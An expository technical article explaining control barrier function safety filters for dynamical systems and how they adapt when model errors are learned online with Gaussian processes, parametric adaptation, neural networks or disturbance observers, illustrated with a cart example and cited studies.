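# Control barrier function safety filters that adapt as the system dynamics are learned

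## What a barrier-function filter does and why it needs a model

A safety filter is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. At every time step, the filter checks the action the controller proposes, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise changes it as little as possible to make it safe. The filter works the same way whether the controller is a human pilot or a partly trained neural network. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function used to decide which actions count as safe. It assigns each state of the machine a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary, and the filter limits how fast that number may fall.

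In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe to be the first use of a CBF-based controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft, a modified F-16. They ran fourteen test scenarios in five flights, some with a pilot deliberately trying to break limits on g-load, altitude or position, and the aircraft stayed within the limits every time. Their system needs a model of the aircraft's dynamics, a function that expresses the safety requirement, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight.

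A safety filter needs a model to predict what an action will do and check whether it is safe. For most machines, the model is the least reliable part of the filter, because engineers rarely have an accurate description of friction, payload or wind. Adaptive filters start from a rough model, learn its error while the machine runs, and allow for the error that remains. Working through the filter with a perfect model first helps show what an adaptive filter has to learn and how accurately.

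### The safe set and the barrier condition

The theory covers systems of the control-affine form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, u is the action, f describes how the system moves on its own and g describes how actions push it. Both f and g may be as nonlinear as they like, as long as u enters linearly. The designer picks a differentiable function h that is nonnegative exactly on the safe states, so that the safe set is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} and its boundary is where h = 0. For a car that follows another car, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use h = D − τv: the gap D to the car ahead, minus the follower's speed v times the shortest acceptable time gap τ.

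Safety now has an exact meaning, forward invariance: a system that starts in C never leaves it. By the chain rule, h changes along a trajectory at the rate

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

where L_f h, the Lie derivative, is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g. The CBF condition asks that

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0

or in short dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, with a positive constant α, the decay rate. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some allowed action satisfies this inequality. Much of the literature puts an increasing function α(h), zero at h = 0, where the constant stands here. The linear version is common too, for example in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026), and it makes the safety argument very short.

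Multiply the condition by e^(αt), which is always positive. The left side turns into the time derivative of e^(αt)h, so this product can never decrease, and therefore

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) e^(−αt).

If h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, because it can shrink towards zero no faster than an exponential that never reaches zero. For a general function α(h), *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which says that a set is invariant if and only if h does not decrease at the boundary. The CBF condition implies this because α(h) is zero there. Both arguments need a controller that is Lipschitz continuous (its output cannot change arbitrarily fast with the state), since otherwise the trajectory may not be well defined.

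Why not simply demand dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere? Earlier work did, and the price was high. A small example shows it, and the same example will serve throughout. A cart moves along a straight track, its position x in metres and its commanded speed u in metres per second, and a steady push d adds to the command:

dx/dt = u + d, with d = 0.3.

The cart is safe while x is at most 1, so h = 1 − x. Here dh/dt = −(u + d). Under the rule dh/dt ≥ 0 the cart could never move towards the boundary, even from a hundred metres away. The CBF condition with α = 2 gives

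u ≤ 2(1 − x) − d

which is 1.7 at x = 0, 0.1 at x = 0.8 and −0.3 at the boundary itself, where the cart has to drive backwards just to cancel the push.

The condition also applies outside the safe set, where h is negative. The inequality forces h to rise there, so a cart that a disturbance has knocked past 1 comes back. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues lists this as a practical benefit when noise and modelling errors are present. The survey also gives a converse. If the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the CBF condition for some increasing function α(h). However, the constant an engineer has picked may be too small to serve as that function, so a filter with α = 2 can still reject actions that would have been safe.

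### The filter as a quadratic program

At a given state many actions usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the proposed action u_nom:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u, since the state is fixed at each decision. Standard solvers handle such problems quickly. Implementations usually solve one program per time step and hold the resulting action until the next.

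With a single constraint and no limits on u the filter does not need a solver. The permitted actions form a half-space, and the nearest permitted action is the point reached by going straight to its edge, in the direction of L_g h. Write s = L_f h + L_g h u_nom + αh for the left side of the condition at the proposed action. Then

u = u_nom + max{0, −s} · L_g hᵀ / ‖L_g h‖².

If s is nonnegative, the filter does nothing; otherwise it adds the smallest correction that brings the left side up to zero. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) derived the case u_nom = 0 and proved that the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz, as the invariance theorem requires, as long as L_g h never vanishes. The version with a proposed action appears in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025), a paper on avoiding moving obstacles.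 For the cart, L_g h = −1 and the formula reduces to a speed limiter, where u is the smaller of u_nom and 2(1 − x) − d.

If L_g h is zero at some state, the formula would divide by zero. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) sets the correction to zero there. This is harmless if h is a CBF, because the condition must then hold at that state whatever the action. If h has only been assumed to be a CBF, the condition may fail there.

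The algebra is harder with several constraints. Closed-form solutions for one or two constraints have existed for some time, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends them to any number by dividing the state space into regions according to which constraints are active. Some CBF filters don't solve a quadratic program. The F-16 system instead mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, using a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe region. Singletary and colleagues chose this method because their barrier function comes from a simulation, and its gradient, which the quadratic program would need, takes a lot of computation for a model of that size.

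In discrete time, the condition is h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_t), with η between 0 and 1. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) use this form in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, where the filter corrects the actions of a learning agent.

A temporal-logic shield does a related job for systems with discrete actions by blocking or replacing any action that could violate a specification. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never open both valves" or "stop within three steps of an alarm". Engineers synthesize the shield from a finite model of the system. Cheng and colleagues describe a learning agent behind a barrier filter as similar to one behind a shield.

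### When the action works through acceleration

The cart above obeys speed commands instantly. Real robots have mass, and their motors produce forces. Take the same track and the same limit, but let the action be an acceleration:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = u.

Now h = 1 − x gives dh/dt = −v, which does not contain u. The CBF condition becomes −v + α(1 − x) ≥ 0. The current state alone determines whether this holds, so the condition permits either every action or none at that instant (Ames et al., 2016).

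The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it along the dynamics before u shows up. It is one for the speed-controlled cart and two for this one; position limits on machines driven by force or torque generally have relative degree two. The remedy of Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, is to apply the barrier idea repeatedly. First define

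ψ₁ = dh/dt + α₁h = −v + α₁(1 − x).

By the exponential argument above, h stays nonnegative as long as ψ₁ does. So treat ψ₁ as a barrier function in its own right. Its derivative is −u − α₁v, which does contain the action, and the condition dψ₁/dt + α₂ψ₁ ≥ 0 becomes

u ≤ α₁α₂(1 − x) − (α₁ + α₂)v.

A function h for which this construction works is called a high-order CBF. With α₁ = α₂ = 2, the limit is u ≤ 4(1 − x) − 4v. A robot 20 centimetres from the boundary, at x = 0.8, and moving towards it at 0.3 metres per second must brake at 0.4 metres per second squared or harder. It has to brake before it reaches the boundary because it cannot stop instantly.

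The guarantee now covers a smaller set, however. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) stresses that the construction makes only the intersection of the sets h ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0 invariant. A robot inside the original safe set may be going too fast to be in the intersection. At x = 0.8, the intersection requires v ≤ 0.4. Suppose the robot arrives there at 1 metre per second and follows the filter's acceleration limit exactly. It first brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared, crosses the boundary after a third of a second and reaches about 1.06 before turning back, even though the filter's inequality holds throughout.

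Xiao and Belta note that a different choice of α₁ can usually repair this. With α₁ = 5, the intersection at x = 0.8 allows speeds up to 1 and the robot stays inside, but the filter requires braking at 5 from the start. If the motor cannot deliver that, the repair fails. If the robot is at the boundary and moving outwards, no choice of α₁ helps. In their simulations of adaptive cruise control, Xiao and Belta replace the constants with square-root, linear and quadratic functions, and the results depend heavily on which one they use. The survey by Ames and colleagues covers the linear case as exponential CBFs, for which the designer can set the constants with standard linear feedback design tools.

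The construction fails for some systems. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the action is multiplied by −z₁ in the second derivative, where z₁ is a state variable. When z₁ = 0, the action has no effect on the second derivative, so the relative degree is undefined there, and no choice of the functions α₁ and α₂ yields a high-order CBF.

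Differentiating more than once also requires more of the model when the error is in the velocity equation and depends on position. The second differentiation then introduces the error's slope with respect to position, so a learned model has to estimate both the error and its slope accurately. If the unknown push acts on the acceleration, it shifts the limit by d, exactly as for the simple cart.

### What a wrong model costs

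In the closed-form filter, everything except u_nom, h and α comes from the model, because L_f h contains f and L_g h contains g. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) state in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* that the quadratic program requires perfect knowledge of the dynamics. An engineer has only a nominal model, which may be poor. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a robot model that leaves out friction and compliance. The difference between the true dynamics and the nominal model is the residual, d.

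Suppose the engineer who built the cart's filter did not know about the push. The nominal model is dx/dt = u, and the filter enforces u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.8 it permits a speed of 0.4, when the correct limit is 0.1. If the controller keeps pressing towards the boundary, the true motion is

dx/dt = 2(1 − x) + 0.3

and the cart crosses x = 1 after about 0.42 seconds. It comes to rest at x = 1.15, where the filter's command of −0.3 at last balances the push. An aggressive controller is not needed for this. One that proposes u = 0 all the time ends up in the same place, because the filter sees no reason to interfere until the cart has already crossed the line.

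The overshoot is d/α, here 0.3/2 = 0.15, and similar bounds hold more generally. Xu and colleagues showed that under a sufficiently small persistent disturbance an enlarged safe set remains stable, and that the enlargement grows with the size of the disturbance. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) uses an enlarged set of the same form, h ≥ −ε/α, with the proviso that entering the strip between the two boundaries must not be catastrophic. A CBF filter with a slightly wrong model therefore fails by a bounded amount, which may be acceptable if x = 1 is a line painted on the floor but not if it is the edge of a table.

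A larger α reduces the overshoot. With α = 10 the cart would stop at 1.03, but the filter would also permit a speed of 2 at x = 0.8, which leaves much less time to correct any other error. The other quick fix is to assume the worst case. An engineer who knows only that d is at most 1 can subtract 1 from the limit. The cart is then safe, but because the real push is only 0.3, it never gets beyond x = 0.65 and leaves 35 centimetres of usable track unused. Learning d is worthwhile because it can reduce this loss.

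The designer also needs the model earlier, to choose h. Suppose the cart's motor accepts no command below −0.2. For the nominal model, h = 1 − x is a valid CBF, since at the boundary the filter needs only u ≤ 0. For the true cart it needs u ≤ −0.3, which the motor cannot supply, so the cart will drift over the line whatever the filter does. Learning d would reveal this problem but not fix it. Castañeda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a function designed with the nominal model is also a CBF for the true system. They call the assumption standard in this literature and argue that a large class of systems meets it, provided the designer knows how the actuators enter the dynamics.

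Limits on the action make a valid h hard to find even with a perfect model. How to construct CBFs under input limits for constraints of higher relative degree was still an open question in 2016, according to the original paper by Ames and colleagues. One approach that has since proved practical is to simulate an evasive manoeuvre from the current state and let h be the smallest clearance along the way. The F-16 system uses a modified form of this approach. The simulation relies on the dynamics model for the whole manoeuvre, so errors in the model can build up.

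### Learning the residual with a Gaussian process

The measured change in state minus the change the nominal model predicts for the same action gives a noisy measurement of the residual d. For the cart, this is the observed speed minus the commanded speed. These measurements exist only at states the machine has visited, but the filter needs an estimate of d at the current state, along with some measure of how reliable that estimate is.

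Cheng, Castañeda, Capone and their colleagues all use Gaussian process (GP) regression for this. A GP treats the unknown function as random, in such a way that its values at any finite set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) fixes how strongly the values at two states go together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where a is the typical size of the function and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which its values stay similar. Given readings y = (y₁, …, y_n) at states x₁, …, x_n with noise of variance s², the prediction at a new state x has mean and variance

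μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, I is the identity matrix, and c(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each data point. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, with most of the weight on nearby ones. The variance starts from its value before any data, k(x, x) = a², and the second term subtracts the amount by which the data reduce it. Close to a data point, c(x) is large and little variance remains. Far from all data, c(x) is nearly zero, so the variance returns to a² and the mean to zero, and the prediction again relies on the nominal model.

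For the cart, take a = 0.5, ℓ = 0.2 and noise of standard deviation 0.05, and suppose the only reading is y = 0.3 at x = 0.5. The prediction there is μ = 0.30 with σ = 0.05. Thirty centimetres further on, at x = 0.8, it is μ = 0.10 with σ = 0.47, hardly better than having no data. A filter that used only this mean would still permit a speed of 0.30, three times the correct limit. Adaptive filters account for the uncertainty in the prediction by tightening the condition by a multiple of σ. A second reading at x = 0.8 would reduce σ there to about 0.05.

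Much of this depends on the kernel. With ℓ = 2 instead of 0.2, the single reading at x = 0.5 gives μ = 0.29 and σ = 0.09 at x = 0.8. The resulting speed limit is 0.11, which is almost exactly right. The longer length scale works well here because the push is constant. If the push had doubled between 0.5 and 0.8, σ at x = 0.8 would still have been 0.09, because σ² depends only on the kernel, the noise level and where the readings were taken, not on the readings y themselves.

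## Choosing which part of the dynamics to learn

The cart has one state and one unknown push, so only the push has to be learned. A quadrotor has twelve states (three numbers each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate), and several of its equations may be wrong at once. But the filter uses the model only to compute dh/dt, which is a single number, so an engineer can learn the error in every equation or just the error in dh/dt. The engineer also has to decide whether to let the learned error depend on the action. A mistake in this decision is dangerous because the filter needs its strongest actions close to the boundary.

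### The full residual or only its effect on h

Write f₀ and g₀ for the nominal model. The most direct approach is to assume

dx/dt = f₀(x) + g₀(x)u + d(x)

and fit one GP to each entry of the vector d, with training data obtained as for the cart. Equations that merely define velocity as the rate of change of position are exact and need no GP. The filter then adds ∇h·d, the gradient of h times the predicted residual, to its condition. Since d has nothing to do with h, the engineer can add an obstacle or move a limit without retraining, and a path planner can use the same model.

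The alternative is to learn the product ∇h·d directly, as a single scalar function. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, measure it by comparing h at two successive time steps:

z = (h(x(t+Δt)) − h(x(t)))/Δt − (the nominal prediction of dh/dt).

They assign each measurement to the midpoint between the two states. Learning only the part of the dynamics that affects h leaves out irrelevant model errors and requires one regression instead of many. GPs on the full dynamics also scale poorly with the number of states, which an earlier paper by the same group, *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems with Uncertain Input Effects* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2020), gives as the main reason for this approach.

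Learning the scalar function instead of the full residual saves less data than it may seem to, because the scalar function still takes the whole state as its input, so the machine still has to visit the relevant states. Sometimes the scalar is even the harder function to learn. For example, suppose a steady wind pushes a robot east across a floor at 0.3 metres per second, and h is the robot's distance to a round post. The full residual consists of two constants, 0.3 and 0. The scalar residual is +0.3 due east of the post, where the wind blows the robot away from it, −0.3 due west, and zero due north and south. A GP would need readings from all around the post to learn the scalar residual.

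The scalar model is also specific to one h. Castañeda and colleagues fit a second GP for their control Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its goal and which the controller is designed to reduce. A robot with twenty obstacles would need twenty GPs. If the robot has logged its raw states and actions, the engineer can recompute the training data for a new h from the log. The scalar model seems the better choice for one or two fixed limits, but the full residual seems better for a changing scene.

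Both approaches take h as given, and so assume that a function designed on the nominal model is a CBF for the true system. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) relax this assumption by learning corrections to h as well as to f and g. They start from a handcrafted h whose safe set is smaller than necessary and use a neural network to enlarge it. They still assume that the nominal and true systems have the same relative degree. If that is false, u does not appear in dh/dt as the filter requires, and correcting the size of the terms will not help.

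### When the error depends on the action

A residual d(x) leaves the action's effect, g, unchanged from the nominal model. This can fit badly, as in the 2021 paper's cruise-control simulation. The nominal model gives the car a mass of 1,650 kilograms, but the true car weighs 3,300. Every coefficient of rolling resistance is also twice its nominal value, so resistance divided by mass is the same in both models. The nominal model is therefore exactly right when the car coasts, and the entire error lies in how the wheel force acts. This error is proportional to the force. For a braking force of 3,300 newtons, the nominal model predicts a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, but the car achieves 1.

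A GP for d(x) could only average the contradictory data it would get here, since at the same speed and distance the error is zero while coasting and large while braking. In the simulation, the controller based on the nominal model broke the safe-distance rule after about 7 seconds. Castañeda and colleagues then learned an error term that depends on the action, using 189 data points from seven runs. With this term, the car kept a safe distance and closely matched its behavior under a controller that used the true model.

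Errors in g are harder to handle than errors in f because their effect grows with the action. Suppose the cart's motor has an unknown gain error b, so that dx/dt = (1 + b)u + d and the total error is d + bu. If only d is uncertain, a filter with no limits on u can always overcome the margin by reversing harder. If b is uncertain too, reversing harder also widens the margin, and if b might be as low as −1, the filter cannot rely on the motor to move the cart.

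The training data raise another problem. Write the error in dh/dt as Δ(x, u) = Δ₁(x) + Δ₂(x)u. Nobody can measure Δ₁ and Δ₂ separately, because each reading contains only their sum at the action the machine happened to take. The 2020 paper solves this with a kernel for the sum. Treat Δ₁ and Δ₂ as independent GPs with kernels k₁ and k₂. The covariance between the error at (x, u) and the error at (x′, u′) is then

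k((x, u), (x′, u′)) = k₁(x, x′) + u u′ k₂(x, x′)

since the cross terms vanish by independence. For m actions, write y = (1, u₁, …, u_m). The kernel becomes yᵀ diag(k₁, …, k_{m+1}) y′, which Castañeda and colleagues call the affine dot product kernel.

Put this kernel into the GP formulas of the previous section. The list c, which holds the kernel values between the query and each data point, now has entries

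c_j = k₁(x, x_j) + u u_j k₂(x, x_j)

and each of these is a straight line in u. The mean is a weighted sum of these entries, and the weights depend only on the data, so the mean is also a straight line in u. The variance starts from k₁(x, x) + u²k₂(x, x) and subtracts a quadratic form in c, which makes it quadratic in u. In short,

μ = b(x)ᵀy and σ² = yᵀC(x)y

for a vector b(x) and a matrix C(x) that the data determine. These two forms keep the filter's optimisation problem convex, so that a standard solver can find its minimum reliably. An ordinary squared-exponential kernel over x and u together would generally lose convexity. It would also return to the nominal model for any action far from those in the data, with σ levelling off at a fixed value however large the action.

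To illustrate the variance formula with the cart, suppose that d is typically about 0.5 in size and b about 0.2, that readings have noise of 0.05, and that all readings come from roughly the same position.

| Commands in the ten readings | σ at u = 0.5 | σ at u = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| all at 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.29 |
| five at 0.5, five at −0.5 | 0.022 | 0.035 |

Ten readings at the same command give almost no information about hard reversing, because many combinations of d and b fit them equally well. Castañeda and colleagues point out that the GP represents this ambiguity as a larger variance. This is an advantage of the method, but the machine still has to try varied actions to reduce that variance.

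The kernel also works with several actions. In a simulated bicycle model with two actions, acceleration and steering, the true response to the acceleration command was 1.5 times the nominal response, and the true response to steering was 0.75 times the nominal. The nominal controller oscillated around its reference path, while the controller with a correction learned from 961 data points converged to it. That experiment was about stability, and the 2021 paper applied the method to safety.

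This approach assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly. Suppose that the cart's motor cannot reverse faster than 0.6 metres per second. Readings at commands of 0.5 and −0.5 do not reveal this limit. After allowing for the push, the model predicts that a command of −1 moves the cart back at 0.7 metres per second, with σ = 0.035. The cart actually moves back at 0.3. The error is more than ten times σ, and it occurs when the filter brakes hardest. Sometimes a change of variable removes the problem. For example, a propeller's thrust rises roughly with the square of its speed, so an engineer can treat thrust as the action instead of speed. Otherwise, the filter should be given the range of actions over which the linear form holds and stay inside it.

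### One Gaussian process for f and g together

When g is uncertain as well as f, an engineer who wants a model that works for any h has to learn every entry of both. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh et al., 2020) collects these entries in one matrix F(x) = [f(x) g(x)], with a row for each of the n states, a column for the drift, and a column for each action.

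A separate GP for every entry ignores any relation between the entries. It does not simplify the computation either, because each measurement of dx/dt depends on both f and g, which couples their estimates. A single GP could instead have a free covariance between every pair of entries. For a quadrotor with 12 states and 4 actions, that takes 3,600 covariance parameters, and the computation needed to train on k data points grows as k³n³.

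Their matrix-variate GP takes a middle course. The covariance between the entry in row i and column j at state x, and the entry in row p and column q at x′, is a product:

A_ip · B_jq(x, x′).

The matrix A describes how errors in different states are correlated, and B does the same for the drift and the actions. If B is a fixed matrix times an ordinary kernel, the quadrotor model has 144 + 25 = 169 covariance parameters plus those of the kernel. The covariance keeps its product form when new data arrive, and training inverts only a k × k matrix. This takes on the order of k³ operations, the same as an exact GP for a single scalar function. The argument that learning the full dynamics takes too much computation is therefore much weaker for this model.

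For a chosen action the variance of dh/dt comes out as

(yᵀB(x, x)y) · (∇hᵀA∇h)

where B now includes the effect of the data. This is again quadratic in u, as with the affine dot product kernel, but a new barrier function changes only the second factor. The engineer computes a new gradient and does not have to fit anything again.

The product form is a strong assumption because it makes the pattern of uncertainty across actions the same for every state, up to scale, and requires the covariance of the measurement noise to be proportional to A. If a state has an exact equation but a poor sensor, its entry in A should be near zero to match the equation but large to match the sensor noise, so σ will be wrong for something whichever the fit favours. Dhiman and colleagues acknowledge that the free covariance is more expressive, but report that their model loses little accuracy. Their comparison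 uses data from a simulated car-like vehicle, so it gives little evidence about machines with very uneven sensors.

### Known features with unknown constants

Sometimes physics gives the form of the residual and leaves only some numbers open. Rolling resistance, for instance, is often modelled as a constant plus a term in speed plus a term in speed squared. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, write the system as

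dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

where F is now a known matrix of features and θ a vector of unknown constants. (This F has nothing to do with Dhiman's matrix.) For the cart, F = 1 and θ = 0.3.

Their adaptive CBF keeps an estimate θ̂ and updates it so that the unknown error cancels out of the safety proof. Let e = θ − θ̂, choose an adaptation gain Γ > 0, and consider

H = h − e²/(2Γ).

For the cart, this changes at the rate

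dH/dt = −(u + θ̂) − e + (e/Γ) dθ̂/dt.

If the engineer sets dθ̂/dt = Γ, the two terms in e cancel. Any command with u ≤ −θ̂ then keeps H from falling. If H starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, and since h is at least as large as H, the cart is safe. The estimate does not have to converge to the true value, but the initial error must be small enough for H to start nonnegative. Taylor and Ames accept this kind of stronger assumption in return for safety at all times.

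The rule u ≤ −θ̂ applies the same overly strict condition, dh/dt ≥ 0, to the estimated model. The update rule also contains no measurement of the push, so in the cart example the estimate rises forever and the cart backs away faster and faster. Taylor and Ames made the controller less conservative by adapting only near the boundary. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) shows, with a one-state example much like the cart, that this modified controller can chatter, switching rapidly between zero and θ̂.

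Their robust adaptive CBF brings back the decay rate. It requires a known bounded set for θ, which gives a largest possible error E, and it shrinks the safe set by E²/(2Γ). The limit for the cart becomes

u ≤ α(h − E²/(2Γ)) − θ̂.

The cart may now approach the edge of the smaller set. A larger Γ makes the smaller set nearly as big as the original, but fast adaptation has known side effects, so Lopez and colleagues prefer to reduce E with data. They use set membership identification, which keeps every parameter value that fits all readings so far, up to an error bound, and discards the rest.

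For the cart, all of the improvement comes from this second part. Suppose the engineer knows only that the push is between 0 and 1, and sets Γ = 10 and α = 2. The safe set shrinks by 5 centimetres. The estimate climbs to its upper limit of 1 within a tenth of a second and stays there, and the cart stops at x = 0.60, short of the 0.65 it reached with the plain worst-case filter. One reading of 0.3, with an error of at most 0.05, narrows the range for the push to between 0.25 and 0.35. E then falls to 0.1, and the cart gets to 0.97. A single reading is enough because the model assumes the push is the same everywhere.

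If the push is 0.6 near the boundary, a filter that makes the same assumption lets the cart reach x = 1.12. The parametric model behaves here like a GP with an infinite length scale, but it gives the engineer one extra check. A new reading near the boundary would put the push between 0.55 and 0.65. This range does not overlap with the earlier one, so no constant fits all the data. A filter that tests for this can fall back on the worst case if the reading comes early enough. With a generous error bound, the ranges would overlap and the test would miss the conflict.

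Unknown constants in g cause trouble for this approach too. *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023) called this case an open field and proposed a design for unknown parameters in both f and g that avoids singularities. A singularity can arise when the controller divides by an estimate of the action's effect and that estimate passes through zero. For unknown constants that enter linearly, *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) ties the update of the estimate to the safety margin. It gives a proof that the filter always permits at least the actions its robust counterpart permits, which the cart's basic adaptation law did not achieve. The experiments are simulations, including one of a planar drone flying through a narrow gate.

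### Neural networks and disturbance observers

A neural network can learn the residual d(x) without a list of features. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) argue that the feature matrix is the weak point of robust adaptive CBFs, because a poor matrix breaks the guarantee. They learn d(x) with a neural ordinary differential equation. The network outputs the residual, a numerical solver integrates the nominal model plus the residual to predict later states, and training reduces the gap between predicted and measured states. This avoids computing dx/dt from noisy data and allows irregularly spaced samples.

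The method needs no training before the flight. The system updates the network twice a second, and the controller, which runs 100 times a second, uses the latest version. Pan and colleagues tested it on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight between obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. This kind of network doesn't output σ, so they estimate its error separately from recent data. With a barrier of relative degree two, the slope of the network's output can also matter.

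Their filter still takes g from the nominal model. This is reasonable for wind but doubtful for a payload, which they also name as a motivation. If a quadrotor carries 20 per cent more mass than its model assumes, the residual in hover is a downward acceleration of about 2 metres per second squared. If the craft doubles its thrust to avoid an obstacle, the residual also doubles, even at the same position and speed. A function of the state alone cannot represent this change. Frequent retraining may eventually correct the error, but the avoidance manoeuvre could be over by then.

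A disturbance observer makes no attempt to learn a function. It treats the residual as a signal in time and tracks its current value. For the cart, a standard design is

d̂ = p + Lx, dp/dt = −L(u + d̂)

with a gain L chosen by the engineer. Differentiating the first equation gives dd̂/dt = L(d − d̂), so the estimate moves towards the true push at a rate proportional to the error. With L = 5 and a constant push of 0.3, an estimate that starts at zero is within 0.002 after one second. If the push changes by at most 0.5 per second, the error eventually stays below 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the filter can use that number as its margin.

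The observer requires very little computation and no features or kernel, and it can track a residual that depends on time as well as position. It needs a bound on how fast the residual changes. A gust that instantly raises the push from 0.3 to 0.8 produces an error of 0.5, whatever the value of L. A higher gain shortens the recovery but amplifies sensor noise. The observer also doesn't store past estimates, so if a cart meets the same slope every day, the observer has to estimate its effect again each time. If g is wrong, the estimate of the push also includes the error bu, which jumps whenever the filter changes the command abruptly. The estimate is therefore least reliable just after the filter intervenes.

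## Bounding the error of the learned model

A disturbance observer has an error bound if the engineer knows how fast the push can change, but a regression model needs a separate argument. Near the boundary, the cart's filter needs a bound on how far the true push d can exceed the prediction μ, since a push weaker than predicted only stops the cart early. Engineers usually use an interval μ ± βσ, where σ is the GP's standard deviation and β is a multiplier, often set to 2. The theorem that Castañeda and colleagues use in their safety proof can require a β above 1,500. Part of the difference is that the larger number covers a whole run and the smaller one a single state, but most of it is because an old proof gives a looser bound than necessary.

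### Two standard deviations

If the true residual d is a random draw from the GP with the chosen kernel, and the measurement noise is Gaussian with the assumed variance, then d(x) at any one state, given the data, is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It lies within 1.96σ of μ with probability 95 per cent, and above μ + 2σ with probability 2.3 per cent. For the cart with its single reading of 0.3 at x = 0.5, the interval μ ± 2σ is 0.20 to 0.40 at x = 0.5 and −0.85 to 1.04 at x = 0.8.

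This interval is easy to compute and needs no constants beyond the kernel and the noise level. Cheng and colleagues use it in their filter for a reinforcement-learning agent. However, the 95 per cent is an average over all the functions the GP could produce. With a thousand carts on a thousand floors, whose pushes vary as the kernel describes, we would expect about 950 of the intervals at a given spot to contain the true value. This doesn't guarantee 95 per cent coverage on any particular floor. If a floor has a ridge that the kernel makes very unlikely, the interval there may be wrong every time the cart passes.

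*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) argues that control with safety guarantees needs a frequentist bound. Such a bound treats the residual as a fixed, unknown function, and its probability refers only to the measurement noise.

### From each point to the whole run

Even if the GP assumption is exactly right, a confidence interval that holds with probability 95 per cent at each point does not make a whole run safe with probability 95 per cent. A filter that decides 100 times a second makes 60,000 decisions in ten minutes, so an interval that fails 5 per cent of the time will fail 3,000 times on average. The failures will cluster, because neighbouring states have similar errors, but one cluster near the boundary can be enough to let the system leave the safe set.

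The correlation between neighbouring states can be taken into account. Let the line x = 1 be a wall 10 metres long, and let a robot drive along it as close as the filter permits. The push towards the wall now varies along its length, with the cart's length scale of ℓ = 0.2 metres. The robot drifts over the line wherever the push stays above μ + βσ for long enough. Before any readings, when σ is the same everywhere, the expected number of places per metre at which the push rises through this level is

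exp(−β²/2) / (2πℓ).

For β = 2 this is 0.11 per metre, or about 1.1 over the whole wall. The push has a 2.3 per cent probability of exceeding the limit at any one place, but a probability of about two thirds of exceeding it somewhere along the wall. Reducing the probability for the whole wall to 1 per cent requires a β of about 3.7.

The controller also chooses where the machine goes, and this choice can favour states where the model underestimates the push. Suppose a planner compares twenty passages, all with the same true push, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If the estimation errors are independent, the chosen estimate is more than two standard deviations too low in 37 per cent of cases. With a correct GP prior, the probability of an error that large in that direction would be 2.3 per cent, even at a state the planner picks after seeing the data. A frequentist interval for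 one state fixed in advance does not protect against this selection effect.

A uniform bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true residual at every state at once. The version that Castañeda and colleagues use also covers every action and every number of readings, so δ applies once to the whole run rather than at each time step. If the bound holds and the filter always finds an action that satisfies the tightened condition, the true CBF condition holds at every instant, and the system stays in the safe set by the exponential argument for h. Castañeda and colleagues point out that a bound for one point at a time would not have been enough to prove their safety theorem.

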